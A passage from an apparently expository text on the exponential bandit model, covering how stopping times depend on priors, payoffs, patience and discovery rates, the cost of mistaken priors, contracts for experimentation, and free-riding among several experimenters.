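In the formula, T* rises linearly with the log-odds of the prior, with slope 1/λ, the mean wait for a breakthrough. Multiplying the prior odds by ten adds ln 10 (about 2.3) mean waits to the stopping time. In the example, that is 230 seconds, whether the odds rise from 1 to 10 or from 10 to 100. The payoffs and the discount rate shift the line up or down without changing its slope.

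| Prior | Odds | Stopping time T* | Change in T* per percentage point of prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 9.5 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| 0.50 | 1 | 119 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| 0.75 | 3 | 229 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| 0.90 | 9 | 339 seconds | 11.1 seconds |
| 0.99 | 99 | 579 seconds | 101 seconds |

From 0.25 to 0.9 each row triples the odds, and each tripling adds 110 seconds.

Most people think in probabilities, and equal changes in the prior probability do not change T* equally. The derivative of T* with respect to the prior is 1/[λp₀(1 − p₀)], which is smallest at a prior of one half and grows without limit as the prior approaches 1. It would also grow near 0, but a person with such a low prior never starts. Raising the prior from 50% to 51% lengthens T* by four seconds, while raising it from 98% to 99% lengthens it by 70. In conversation 95% and 99% both mean "almost certain",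 but T* is nearly three minutes longer at 99%. Someone with a prior of exactly 1 would never stop, because no run of failures can change their mind.

When the prior is high, the exact stopping time matters little because the person will probably succeed before reaching it. With an accurate prior of 0.99, the chance of having no success after 579 seconds is only 1.3%, so planning to stop at 500 seconds gives almost the same expected payoff as planning to stop at 700.

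Separate reasons for confidence each add to the log-odds, and so to the stopping time. Suppose an expert reviews the project before it starts, and experts are three times as likely to report favourably on a good project as on a bad one. A favourable report then triples the odds that the project is good, which adds 110 seconds to the stopping time. The increase is the same whether the person began at 0.3 or 0.9, and whether the report comes before the work starts or halfway through, provided there hasn't been a breakthrough yet.

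The formula also lets us infer a person's prior from when they give up. If someone in the example follows the formula and gives up after 200 seconds, their prior must have been about 0.69. But we can infer this only if we know the other quantities, since a high discount rate also shortens the stopping time and would be easy to mistake for a low prior.

### How often a good project is lost, and how long the work takes

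A person with an accurate prior abandons a good project with probability p₀e^(−λT*). Substituting T* turns this into

(1 − p₀) × p∗₁/(1 − p∗₁),

which falls as the prior rises. It differs from the share of abandoned projects that are good, which stays at 23% in the example.

| Prior | Breakthrough before T* | Good but abandoned | Bad and abandoned | Average time until success or stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
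| 0.25 | 2.3% | 22.7% | 75% | 9.4 seconds |
| 0.50 | 34.8% | 15.2% | 50% | 95 seconds |
| 0.75 | 67.4% | 7.6% | 25% | 125 seconds |
| 0.90 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 10% | 121 seconds |
| 0.99 | 98.7% | 0.3% | 1% | 104 seconds |

A person with a prior of 0.25 tries a project for less than ten seconds and misses 91% of good ones. If the prior is below the stopping belief, they never start, so they miss every good project, but fewer projects are good. The chance that a project is good and the person misses it is therefore highest when the prior equals the stopping belief, where it is 23%.

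The last column shows the expected time until success or stopping, which is

p₀(1 − e^(−λT*))/λ + (1 − p₀)T*.

The first part covers good projects, which end with a breakthrough or at T*, and the second covers bad ones, which always last until T*. The stopping time always rises with the prior, but the expected time rises to a peak of about 126 seconds, near a prior of 0.8, and then falls. Below that prior, more confidence mainly makes the person hold out longer on projects that fail. Above it, failures become so rare that the expected time approaches 100 seconds, the mean wait on a good project. A person who is 99% sure should be prepared to continue almost five times as long as someone at even odds, but should expect the search to last only ten seconds longer.

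### What a wrong prior costs

Everything so far assumes that the prior is accurate. For a project that belongs to a large class, the accurate prior is the fraction of projects in that class that are good. If half of all sites with a certain geology contain oil, for example, the accurate prior for such a site is 0.5. For a one-off project, it is much less clear what would make a prior wrong, and in that case the calculations below show only how much the payoff depends on the starting belief.

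Cohen and Solan give the expected payoff of someone who plays optimally for a wrong prior q when the true prior is p₀. For the exponential bandit, this payoff is U(T), where U is calculated with p₀ and T with q. The following payoffs, in points per second, apply these two formulas to the example.

| True prior | Acts on 0.25 | Acts on 0.50 | Acts on 0.75 | Acts on 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.03 | 8.60 | 7.30 | 6.69 |
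| 0.50 | 10.82 | 13.51 | 13.13 | 12.78 |
| 0.75 | 11.61 | 18.41 | 18.95 | 18.88 |
| 0.90 | 12.09 | 21.36 | 22.45 | 22.53 |

In each row the payoff is highest where the person acts on the true prior. When the true prior is 0.5, an optimist who acts on 0.75 gets 13.13 instead of 13.51, a loss of 0.38. A pessimist who acts on 0.25 gets 10.82, a loss of 2.69, seven times as much. The pessimist loses about three quarters of what trying the project could add to the safe payoff.

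Both are wrong by the same amount in probability and by the same factor in odds, since one multiplies the true odds by three and the other divides them by three. One therefore stops 110 seconds too late and the other 110 seconds too early. The losses differ so much because the extra seconds and the missed seconds are not equally valuable.

The pessimist stops at 9.5 seconds instead of 119 and so misses most of the best part of the search. At 9.5 seconds, the true probability that the project is good is still 0.476. By the one-second comparison that gave the stopping belief, another second of work at that point has an expected net gain of 10.5 points. The person will almost certainly still be searching then, and the gain comes soon enough that discounting hardly reduces it.

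The optimist's deadline is 229 seconds instead of 119. The optimist loses almost nothing in the first extra seconds, because at 119 seconds the person is indifferent between going on and stopping. Continuing through the last second loses about 6 points, but by then there is a 45% chance that a breakthrough has already made the deadline irrelevant, and discounting has cut the value of a point to 15% of what it was at the start. In today's value, the pessimist loses about 323 points in total and the optimist about 46.

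An optimist's losses are also limited. When the true prior is 0.5, even someone who never stops earns 12.5 points per second on average, compared with 10 for a pessimist who never starts. Never stopping is better than never starting whenever the true prior is above the myopic belief of 0.4.

### When pessimism is the cheaper mistake

This asymmetry is specific to the example, and changing the true prior is enough to reverse it. If only a quarter of projects are good, the best plan earns 10.03. A pessimist who never starts earns 10, just 0.03 less, while an optimist who acts on a prior of 0.5 earns only 8.60. At a true prior of 0.3, someone who believes 0.5 earns 9.58, while someone who believes 0.1 doesn't start and earns 10.

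Cohen and Solan prove a general result for an optimist and a pessimist who are wrong by the same amount in probability and who both start the project. If r/λ is above 1, the optimist always does better. If r/λ is below 1, the optimist does better if neither belief exceeds (r/λ + 2)/3, and the pessimist does better if both exceed it.

Differentiating the payoff shows where this threshold comes from. As the mistaken prior q moves away from p₀, the payoff falls at a rate proportional to

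|q − p₀| × (1 − q)^(r/λ − 1) / q^(r/λ + 2).

The first factor is the size of the error, which is the same for both people. The rest decreases in q up to (r/λ + 2)/3, so below that level an underestimate loses more than an overestimate of the same size. In the example, r/λ is 0.83 and the threshold is 0.944. Pessimism can therefore lead to the smaller loss for people who are almost certain, though both losses are tiny there. With a true prior of 0.97, acting on either 0.95 or 0.99 loses about a thousandth of a point per second.

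This theorem depends heavily on the condition that both people start the project. Pessimism helps most on projects that are barely worth trying or not worth trying at all, and a pessimist will often not start those. So the result supports optimism only for projects that even a pessimist would try. Anyone who wants to apply it to other projects has to put their own numbers into U(T).

### Why failure does not correct a wrong prior

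An error in the prior persists while the search continues without success, because each second of failure multiplies everybody's odds by the same factor. An optimist whose odds are three times too high at the start still has odds three times too high when they stop. They switch when they believe the project has a 23% chance of being good, but the true chance is then 9%. A pessimist whose odds are three times too low also switches at a believed 23%, and 48% of the projects they abandon are good.

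A person can discover that their prior is wrong only by comparing results over many projects. With a true prior of 0.5, the optimist expects 67% of projects to succeed before the deadline, but only 45% do, a gap that would soon become obvious. The pessimist expects 2.3% to succeed, and 4.5% do. Both numbers are so small that it would take many projects to notice the difference, and a pessimist who never starts has no results to compare. Pessimism is therefore harder to detect and, in this example, also causes the larger loss.

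It is unclear whether people tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Cohen and Solan studied wrong priors partly because experiments in several fields had found overconfidence, meaning that people put too high a probability on the good state. By contrast, *Why so gloomy?* reports that people in a bandit task with several unknown arms underestimated the average reward rate when asked about it at the end of a game. *Exploration versus exploitation* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) tested the exponential bandit itself in the laboratory and found that people respond to the prior less than the theory predicts.

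### When the prior itself is uncertain

Suppose a person is unsure which prior to use and thinks 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely to be right. Cohen and Solan note that the person should act on the average, 0.7, and stop after 204 seconds. Averaging the two stopping times instead would give 229 seconds, which is a mistake because the project's overall chance of being good is 0.7.

Other people have no probabilities for the candidate priors, or are unwilling to rely on them. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, and often model aversion to it by assuming that the person judges each plan by its worst case. In the exponential bandit, U(T) increases with p₀ for any T above zero, so the worst case is always the lowest prior the person considers possible. Someone who thinks the prior lies anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75 will stop after 9.5 seconds, and someone whose range extends below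 0.2326 will not start. If the prior is in fact 0.5, the loss from this caution is exactly the same as the loss from the pessimism in the table.

Research on other bandit models has found similar effects. Chen and Urgun cite 2012 work by Anderson showing that aversion to ambiguity can make experimentation less valuable. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (2021) adapts the noisy model of Bolton and Harris to a person who is unsure how the random shocks to the payoff are distributed and plans for the worst case. For this person, the risky arm has an extra cost that increases with their aversion to ambiguity. They use the arm only if the value of experimenting, minus this cost, exceeds the forgone safe payoff.

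But ambiguity doesn't shorten every search. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) studies a person who pays to observe a noisy signal before choosing a final bet. More ambiguity makes this person sample for longer, but above a certain level they don't sample at all. The results probably differ because this person's final bet has ambiguous odds, so they want stronger evidence before making it, whereas stopping in the exponential bandit gives a payoff known exactly, which leads a cautious person to stop sooner.

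## How payoffs, the speed of discovery and patience change the stopping time

Two people with the same prior may have to stop at very different times, because the stopping time also depends on the payoffs, the discount rate and the arrival rate. Splitting the logarithm in the formula for T* separates their effects:

T* = (1/λ) × {ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + ln[(g − s)/s] + ln(1 + λ/r)}.

The sum in braces is how far the log-odds must fall from the prior to the stopping belief. Without a breakthrough they fall at speed λ, so dividing the sum by λ gives the stopping time. In the example, the three terms are 0 for the even prior, 0.41 for the payoffs and 0.79 for patience. Their sum is 1.19, so at a speed of 0.01 per second the log-odds take 119 seconds to reach the stopping belief.

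The safe payoff and the discount rate affect only how far the belief must fall before the agent stops, so the direction of their effect on the stopping time is clear. The arrival rate also affects how fast the belief falls, and raising it can lengthen or shorten the stopping time.

### Payoffs

A larger payoff on a good project lengthens the search, and a larger safe payoff shortens it. With λ fixed, the derivatives are

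∂T*/∂g = 1/[λ(g − s)] and ∂T*/∂s = −g/[λs(g − s)].

In the example, raising a good project's payoff by one point per second adds 6.7 seconds to T*, while raising the safe arm's payoff by one point per second removes 16.7 seconds. Both changes shift the lasting gain from a breakthrough by the same amount, in opposite directions, because that gain depends on g − s. The safe payoff has the larger effect because the person gives it up for certain while working on the project, but gets the project's payoff only if the project is good.

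If the safe payoff is 5, the person should keep trying for 217 seconds before giving up, but if it is 15, they should try for only 38 seconds. If it is 17.2 or more, they should not start. The payoffs affect T* only through the ratio of g to s, so doubling the lump sums has the same effect as halving the safe payoff to 5, and multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves T* unchanged.

The stopping time grows much more slowly than the prize. If the lump sums were a hundred times as large, the person should wait 631 seconds, only about five times as long as before. The stopping time depends on the logarithm of the payoffs because each second of failure reduces the odds by a constant factor. A project with a huge prize is worth pursuing at much lower odds, but the odds don't take very long to fall that far.

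### Patience

A higher discount rate shortens the search:

∂T*/∂r = −1/[r(r + λ)].

In the example, raising r by 10% reduces T* by about five seconds. An impatient person stops sooner because the cost of working comes before most of the gain.

The table shows the effect of much larger changes. It gives patience as 1/r, the time scale on which the person discounts. If r represents the risk that the opportunity ends, 1/r is the average time until it ends.

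| 1/r | Stopping belief | Stopping time T* |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (myopic) | 0.400 | 41 seconds |
| 12 seconds | 0.373 | 52 seconds |
| 2 minutes (the example) | 0.233 | 119 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 0.049 | 297 seconds |
| 200 minutes | 0.0055 | 520 seconds |
| 2,000 minutes | 0.0006 | 750 seconds |

As r grows, the term ln(1 + λ/r) goes to zero and T* approaches the time at which a myopic person would quit, which is zero if their prior is at or below s/g. As r goes to zero, T* grows without limit, but only logarithmically. Someone a thousand times as patient as the person in the example should hold out about six times as long. When r is small, the stopping odds are roughly proportional to r, so a person with ten times the patience stops at about a tenth of the odds. Continued failure takes 230 seconds to cut the odds to a tenth, so tenfold patience adds about that much to T*, and the last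 steps in the table are close to this figure.

The patience term also gives the length of the phase in which the person works at an expected loss, between the myopic belief and the stopping belief. It lasts

(1/λ) × ln(1 + λ/r),

or 79 seconds in the example. Neither the payoffs nor the prior appear in this expression, as long as the prior is at least s/g. Since ln(1 + x) is never more than x, the phase can never last longer than 1/r. A person who discounts on a scale of two minutes should therefore never spend more than two minutes on a project that currently pays less on average than the safe arm. This limit holds even for an enormous prize, because a larger prize also lowers the myopic belief and so postpones the start of the phase.

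### Faster discovery with lump sums of the same size

The effect of λ depends on what stays fixed when it changes. Suppose first that the size of the lump sums stays at 2,500 points, so that g = λh rises with λ. This would fit a better drilling team at the same oil site, which would make the same finds sooner. At a prior of 0.5, the stopping time rises and then falls:

| λ per second | Mean wait on a good project | g | Stopping time T* | Good projects found by T* |
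|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 143 seconds | 17.5 | 46 seconds | 28% |
| 0.01 | 100 seconds | 25 | 119 seconds | 70% |
| 0.015 | 67 seconds | 37.5 | 136 seconds | 87% |
| 0.05 | 20 seconds | 125 | 88 seconds | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 10 seconds | 250 | 57 seconds | 99.7% |

Below a λ of about 0.0063 the project isn't worth starting. The peak, 136 seconds, comes at a λ of just under 0.015.

This happens because a higher λ has two opposing effects. It makes success more likely per unit of effort, so the project remains worth trying at lower beliefs, and the belief has further to fall before stopping. But it also makes the belief fall faster, because failure is stronger evidence that the project is bad. Twenty seconds without success is much stronger evidence if a good project takes ten seconds on average than if it takes 100.

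When λ rises, the belief has further to fall before it reaches the stopping belief, but it also falls faster. If λ rises by 1% from 0.01, the longer distance adds 2.2 seconds to T* and the higher speed removes 1.2, so T* rises by one second. If λ rises by 1% from 0.05, the longer distance adds only 0.4 seconds and the higher speed removes 0.9, so T* falls. The longer distance adds less time in the second case because the stopping belief is already very low, at 1.2%.

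To prove that there is always exactly one peak, write N(λ) for the distance:

N(λ) = ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + ln[(λh − s)/s] + ln(1 + λ/r).

Each logarithm that contains λ rises with it at a decreasing rate, so N is increasing and concave. Where N is positive, T* = N/λ, and its derivative is

dT*/dλ = [λN′(λ) − N(λ)]/λ².

The sign depends on the bracket, whose derivative, λN″(λ), is negative. The bracket therefore falls as λ rises and can change sign only once. At the λ where the project first becomes worth starting, N is zero and the bracket equals λN′, which is positive, so T* rises at first. For very large λ, λN′ approaches 2 while N grows without limit, so the bracket is negative and T* falls.

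A graph of N against λ shows the same argument. T* is the slope of the line from the origin to the point on the curve at λ. The curve starts on the horizontal axis to the right of the origin and flattens out as λ increases, so T* rises until the line is tangent to the curve and then falls.

As λ rises, the search always gets longer when measured in mean waits, from N = 1.2 at a λ of 0.01 to N = 5.7 at 0.1. The person misses a good project with probability e^(−λT*) = e^(−N), so a higher λ makes them less likely to miss one, even when they search for fewer seconds.

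### Faster discovery with the same average payoff

Now suppose g stays at 25 while λ changes, so that lump sums that arrive more often are also smaller. This compares a project that pays large sums rarely with one that pays small sums often, when both earn the same on average if good.

| λ per second | Size of lump sums | T* at a prior of 0.5 | T* at a prior of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5,000 | 175 seconds | 6 seconds |
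| 0.01 | 2,500 | 119 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 0.017 | 1,471 | 89 seconds | 39 seconds |
| 0.05 | 500 | 47 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 0.1 | 250 | 30 seconds | 21 seconds |

At a prior of 0.5, faster discovery shortens the search throughout. At 0.3, which is below the myopic belief of 0.4, it lengthens the search at first and then shortens it. The same proof covers both cases. With g fixed, the distance is

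N(λ) = m + ln(1 + λ/r), where m = ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + ln[(g − s)/s].

The constant m is the distance from the prior to the myopic belief. It is positive if the prior is above s/g, zero if they are equal, and negative if the prior is below. As before, the bracket λN′ − N falls as λ rises. Near λ = 0 it is close to −m. If the prior is at or above s/g, the bracket is therefore negative for every positive λ, and T* falls throughout. If the prior is below s/g, the bracket starts out positive, and since it must eventually become negative, T* rises to one peak and then falls. (When λ is very low in this second case, N is negative and the person should not start.)

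Someone whose belief is above the myopic threshold has a reason to use the project even if it reveals nothing, since it pays more than the safe arm on average. If λ is tiny, their belief hardly moves and they may stay for hours. Faster discovery mainly shortens the time during which bad luck could plausibly explain the lack of success. Someone whose belief is below the threshold would use the project only for the information. They won't start if the information comes too slowly, so λ must first be high enough to make trying the project worthwhile.

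### Projects that end with one success

Many projects pay only once. A team that proves a theorem has no use for further successes on the same theorem. Suppose that a success is worth V when it comes and ends the project, that working costs c per unit of time, and that giving up is worth nothing. A further instant dt of work costs c dt and brings V with probability λp dt. The person should therefore continue as long as λpV is greater than c, and the stopping belief is

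p = c/(λV).

As in the main model, looking one instant ahead is enough, because belief can only fall until a success arrives. The stopping time is

T* = (1/λ) × {ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + ln[(λV − c)/c]}.

The discount rate does not affect the stopping time, so patient and impatient people give up at the same time. At the stopping belief, the cost of the next instant and the possible prize come at the same moment, so discounting does not change how they compare. Patience still affects how much the opportunity is worth at the start.

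This seems to contradict the main model of Keller and colleagues, where patience matters a good deal. In fact the two rules are the same. Measure everything relative to taking the safe arm for ever. Working on the project then costs the safe payoff, so c = s. A breakthrough brings a lump sum, worth h on average, and the lasting gain of (g − s)/r from the one-second comparison. The prize is therefore

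V = h + (g − s)/r.

Putting these into c/(λV) and using λh = g gives

s / [g + λ(g − s)/r] = rs / [(r + λ)(g − s) + rs],

which is p∗₁. In the example the prize is 2,500 + 1,800 = 4,300 points and the cost is 10 points per second. The stopping belief is 10/(0.01 × 4,300), or 0.2326, as before.

Patience therefore affects the stopping time by changing the value of the income after the first success, which is 1,800 points here. It doesn't change the value of the first lump sum. If a good project could pay only one lump sum of 2,500 points, after which the person had to return to the safe arm, everyone would stop at the myopic belief of 0.4, however patient they were. The more lasting income a success brings, the more the stopping time depends on the discount rate.

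Patience also matters when results come late. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, study projects whose results arrive only after a fixed delay Δ. A single investor pays immediately but receives the prize later, and so needs a belief of at least c e^(rΔ)/(λV) to invest. They cite a median of 7.3 years from the first human trial of a drug to its approval. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that delay would raise the required belief by 44%. It would also complicate the stopping rule, because money spent while earlier results are outstanding may only duplicate a success already on its way. A funding agency would then do best to let its spending fall and rise again, whereas without a delay it would spend at the full rate and then stop for good.

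### Is learning the reason for the peak?

With V and c fixed, the stopping time for a single success also rises and then falls as λ increases, for any prior. The earlier proof applies because ln(λV − c) is again increasing and concave in λ.

Hu and Zou (2025), in *Efficient Resource Allocation in Discrete-time Breakthrough Bandit Models*, find the same pattern in a somewhat different problem and call it the Goldilocks principle. In each period, a person decides what fraction a of the period to spend on the project. A good project then has a breakthrough with probability 1 − e^(−λa), so additional work within a period is less and less productive, and it is best to spread the work out. The person spends less and less time on the project but never gives it up entirely, and their belief approaches a limit without reaching it.

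Without a breakthrough, the total time they spend is still finite, and equals the time it takes for belief to fall to that limit. The limit is again c/(λV), where c is one period's safe payoff and V is the discounted gain from being able to use a good project from the next period on. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, a good project worth twice as much as the safe arm, and a prior of 0.5, the total time peaks at about 5.3 periods when λ is 0.24 and falls to 2.9 periods when λ is 1.

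Earlier researchers disagreed about the effect of faster discovery. According to Hu and Zou, Malueg and Tsutsui predicted in 1997 that it would always lead to more work on the project. In the same year, Choi found that faster discovery could lengthen the search when the prior was low and shorten it when the prior was high, which resembles the result above for a fixed average payoff.

Hu and Zou argue that learning alone cannot explain the peak, because it remains when the problem lasts only one period, with no later decision to make. This is correct for their model. In a single period, the value of a little more work on a good project is proportional to λe^(−λa), where a is the amount of work already planned. This value rises with λ up to 1/a and then falls. When λ is high, the planned work will probably produce a success, and any extra work would then be wasted. Even someone certain that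 the project is good would therefore plan fewer hours.

This kind of waste cannot occur in the continuous-time model, because the person sees a success as soon as it happens and stops searching. In that model the stopping time falls because failure lowers belief faster, and someone certain that the project is good would never give up. A laboratory that has to order a month of tests in advance may order fewer because some would probably be redundant, while one that reads each result as it arrives stops early because the failures have lowered its belief that the project is good.

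The stopping belief also depends on how finely people can divide their effort. In an earlier version of *Optimal Allocation Strategies in a Discrete-Time Exponential Bandit Problem*, Hu and Zou (2024) compare people who can divide each period between the arms with people who must spend all of it on one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a λ of 1.5 and a good project worth twice the safe arm, the all-or-nothing group stops at a belief of 0.143, while the flexible group still does some work at any belief above 0.074.

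### Ability and the time to give up

The arrival rate can also stand for a person's ability. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, use the single-success model this way, but with separate attempts instead of continuous time. Each attempt costs c and, if the project is good, succeeds with probability λ, which is higher for an abler person. A success is worth 1.

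The last attempt worth making is the one at which λ times the current belief still covers c. At that point the odds are c/(λ − c). Each failure multiplies the odds by 1 − λ, so the number of attempts before giving up is

t = 1 + ln{[c/(λ − c)] × [(1 − p₀)/p₀]} / ln(1 − λ),

rounded down to a whole number. The 1 is there because the person makes the first attempt before seeing any failure. The discount rate is absent, as in the continuous version.

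With a prior of 0.5 and a cost of 0.05 per attempt, the formula gives:

| Chance of success per attempt on a good project | Attempts by the formula | Whole attempts | Good projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 5.9 | 5 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 4 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2 | 99% |

The least able person barely finds the project worth one attempt. The most able gives up after two failures, because these lower the belief from 50% to 1%. Halac and colleagues explain the hump with the same two forces. An abler person gains more from another attempt at any given belief, but has a lower belief after the same number of failures. An employer who sees someone give up early therefore cannot tell from this alone whether that person is very good or very bad at the work.

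### When an employer sets the stopping time

This matters when one person pays for the search and another carries it out. Halac and colleagues consider an employer who owns the project and receives the prize, and a worker who bears the cost of each attempt. The worker knows whether their ability is high or low. The employer may be unable to observe that ability, a problem economists call adverse selection, or the worker's effort, a problem they call moral hazard.

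Neither problem alone causes a loss in their main model. If only effort is hidden, the employer can in effect sell the project to the worker, who pays a fee equal to the project's expected earnings after costs and keeps the whole prize if they succeed. The worker then faces the same problem as a person working alone and stops at the efficient time. If only ability is hidden, the employer can pay exactly c for each attempt, up to a limit that depends on the ability the worker reports. Workers break even whatever they report, so they have no reason to lie.

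These solutions fail when both problems occur at once. The employer cannot pay for attempts that might not take place, so it has to tie pay to success. But any contract that gets a low-ability worker to try is worth more to a high-ability one, who is more likely to succeed. The employer therefore has to leave high-ability workers some of the profit to stop them from pretending to have low ability. Shortening the contract for low-ability workers reduces this extra pay. Halac and colleagues prove that in the best set of contracts, high-ability workers stop at the efficient time and low-ability workers stop at or before theirs. As the periods become very short, low-ability workers always stop too early.

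Applying their method to a small case shows the trade-off. Take a prior of 0.5, a cost of 0.05, no discounting, and a success rate per attempt of 0.2 for able workers and 0.12 for low-ability workers. The efficient limits are five attempts for able workers and three for low-ability workers. The employer can offer a contract that pays the worker at the start and charges a penalty if there is no success by the deadline. The penalty must make the last attempt worthwhile for a low-ability worker, who by then is more pessimistic, so it rises from 0.83 for a contract of one attempt to 0.95 for three. An able worker who took the same contract would be less likely to pay the penalty, and a longer contract makes this advantage larger.

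| Attempt allowed to low-ability workers | Added value from each low-ability worker | Added pay to each high-ability worker |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0100 | 0.033 |
| Second | 0.0058 | 0.028 |
| Third | 0.0021 | 0.024 |

If 10% of workers are able, the third attempt adds about 0.0019 per worker on average and costs the employer 0.0024, so the limit for low-ability workers drops to two attempts. If 20% are able, the limit drops to one, and if 25% are able, the employer no longer hires low-ability workers.

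A better pool of workers can therefore produce fewer successes. In this case, as the share of able workers rises from 10% to 25%, the share of projects that succeed falls from about 13.5% to 8.4%. With efficient stopping, the success rate would have risen from 17.7% to 20.3%. Halac and colleagues prove that such a fall is possible, and warn against treating a high success rate as evidence of good underlying conditions. They suggest the same mechanism may help explain why farmers in developing countries are slow to adopt new technologies.

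The claim that one hidden fact does no harm depends on the worker being able to pay a fee or a penalty, which many inventors and employees can't do. Lee, Fuchs and Dumav (2024), in *Exploitation Payoffs and Incentives for Exploration*, study a worker who has no money and whose effort is hidden. The employer can't charge the worker for the project, so the worker keeps some of the gains, and this alone can make the employer end the search too early.

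The strength of this effect depends on what happens after the breakthrough. If success brings a single prize to divide, any increase in the worker's share reduces the employer's share by the same amount. In a start-up, however, giving the founder a larger stake may improve how the company is later run, so that the investor also gains, up to some level. Lee and colleagues show that the investor may then allow a longer search, even if, for any given payment to the founder, the investor would earn less from the company than from the single prize.

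In *Rewarding success and failure* (2026), Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov show that the distortion reverses direction for some workers. They consider a worker who first looks for a cheap way to make something and then has to make it whether or not the search succeeds. The worker has private information about the prior instead of about λ, and cannot be made to bear an expected loss. After a failed search, the employer therefore has to cover the worker's expected production cost. An optimist posing as a pessimist would expect a lower cost than the employer pays for, and would keep the difference.

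Letting pessimists search for longer makes this pretence less profitable, because complete failure becomes rarer and repeated failure eventually brings both beliefs close to zero. If each attempt is very likely to reveal a good project, the optimists' prior is low enough and effort is only a small burden on the worker, the employer gains most when pessimists search past their efficient stopping time and optimists stop before theirs. The employer may even pay pessimists a bonus after a failed search, though always less than after a success. If the main difficulty is instead getting people to work, both kinds of worker stop too early.

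## Several experimenters: the joint optimum and the symmetric equilibrium

So far one person has done all the searching and received all the benefit. Now suppose that N people face the same decision, each with one unit of the resource. In Keller and colleagues' game, each player has her own copy of both arms, and all players share one belief because their projects are of the same kind and they see each other's results. In the drug example, the players are health authorities in different jurisdictions. In the oil example, they are companies that can all drill at the same new site.

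Each player keeps her own lump sums, and one player's breakthrough does not reduce what the others can earn from a good project. This rules out patent races, in which the first success shuts out the rivals. The players affect each other only through what they learn, and since everyone can use the same result, information is a public good. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, pointed out that this creates a free-rider problem, because each player would like the others to do the experimenting.

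### What the group should do

Suppose first that the players want to maximise their joint payoff. The one-second comparison from the one-person case still works, with one change. When a player works for one more second before everybody stops, she alone gives up s − gp points. But with probability λp she has a breakthrough, and then all N players switch to the project and earn g instead of s for ever. The group should therefore stop when

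r(s − gp) = Nλp(g − s),

which gives the stopping belief

p∗N = rs / [(r + Nλ)(g − s) + rs].

In the example, a player who experiments for one more second gives up 10 − 25p points, and the chance of a breakthrough is worth 18p points to each player. A player on her own stops when 18p = 10 − 25p, at a belief of 0.233. Two players gain 36p points between them, so they should stop at 0.164. Three gain 54p points and should stop at 0.127.

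The Bellman equation confirms this and shows how the group should divide the work. Let u be the average payoff per player and K the total resource on risky arms. Then

u(p) = s + max over K of K[b(p) − c(p)/N],

where b and c are the value of information and the opportunity cost, as before. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, read the bracket as a shared cost set against a benefit that every player receives in full. The players can split the cost of an experiment N ways, but they don't have to split what it teaches them. Since K multiplies the whole bracket, the best K is either 0 or N: everyone works at beliefs above p∗N, and no one does below it.

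This equation has the same solution as the one-person problem with lump sums that arrive N times as often and are 1/N the size. The stopping belief depends on the discount rate r and the number of players N only through r/N, so two people who cooperate stop at the same belief as one person with half the discount rate.

### More work in less time

A lower stopping belief means more experimentation in total. The lemma about the amount of experimentation gives the group's total work without a breakthrough, and since N people work at once, the calendar time is this amount divided by N. At a prior of 0.5 the example gives:

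| Players | Stopping belief | Total work | Calendar time | Good projects missed | Payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.233 | 119 seconds | 119 seconds | 30% | 13.51 |
| 2 | 0.164 | 163 seconds | 81 seconds | 20% | 14.29 |
| 3 | 0.127 | 193 seconds | 64 seconds | 14% | 14.79 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 297 seconds | 30 seconds | 5% | 16.10 |

Ten people should do about two and a half times as much work in total as one person before giving up, which takes them a quarter of the time. They stop at a much lower belief than a person alone would, though an outsider who saw them give up after 30 seconds might think them impatient.

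Adding people doesn't always shorten the calendar time before the group should give up. At a prior of 0.3, which is below the myopic belief, one person should persist for 35 seconds and a pair for 39. At a prior of 0.2, one person shouldn't start at all, while a pair should try for 12 seconds and a group of three for 18. This is the earlier result about faster discovery with the same average payoff, with Nλ in place of λ.

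Most of what a pair gains by sharing results comes from learning faster. A person alone expects 13.51 points per second. If both players followed the one-person rule and worked until belief fell to 0.233, each would expect 14.16, which is more than four fifths of the way to the joint optimum of 14.29. Continuing until belief falls to 0.164 adds the remaining 0.13.

### What each player wants to do

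Now let each player maximise her own payoff. Write M for the total effort of the others at the current belief and k for her own. Over the next instant she pays only for her own work, but a breakthrough can come from anyone, so news arrives at rate (M + k)λp. The same steps as in the one-person case then give

u(p) = s + M b(p) + max over k of k[b(p) − c(p)].

The term M b is her gain from the others' work, which costs her nothing. In the last term she compares the full cost of her own work with the benefit to herself, while a group would divide the cost by N. She works fully if b > c, stays on the safe arm if b < c, and is indifferent if b = c.

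The rule becomes easier to use without b. If she is indifferent, then b = c and the equation reduces to u = s + Mc. If she prefers to work, u is higher than this, and if she prefers the safe arm, it is lower. So her best response is

- full effort if u(p) > s + M(s − gp),
- no effort if u(p) < s + M(s − gp),
- any split if the two sides are equal.

In words, a player works only if her gain over the safe payoff exceeds the total cost the others are bearing at that moment. The more they work, the larger the gain she requires. When others are working, she may get the news without doing anything, so her prospects are already better and a breakthrough of her own would improve them by less. Above the myopic belief, s − gp is negative, which means the project pays more than the safe arm right away, so everyone works whatever the others do.

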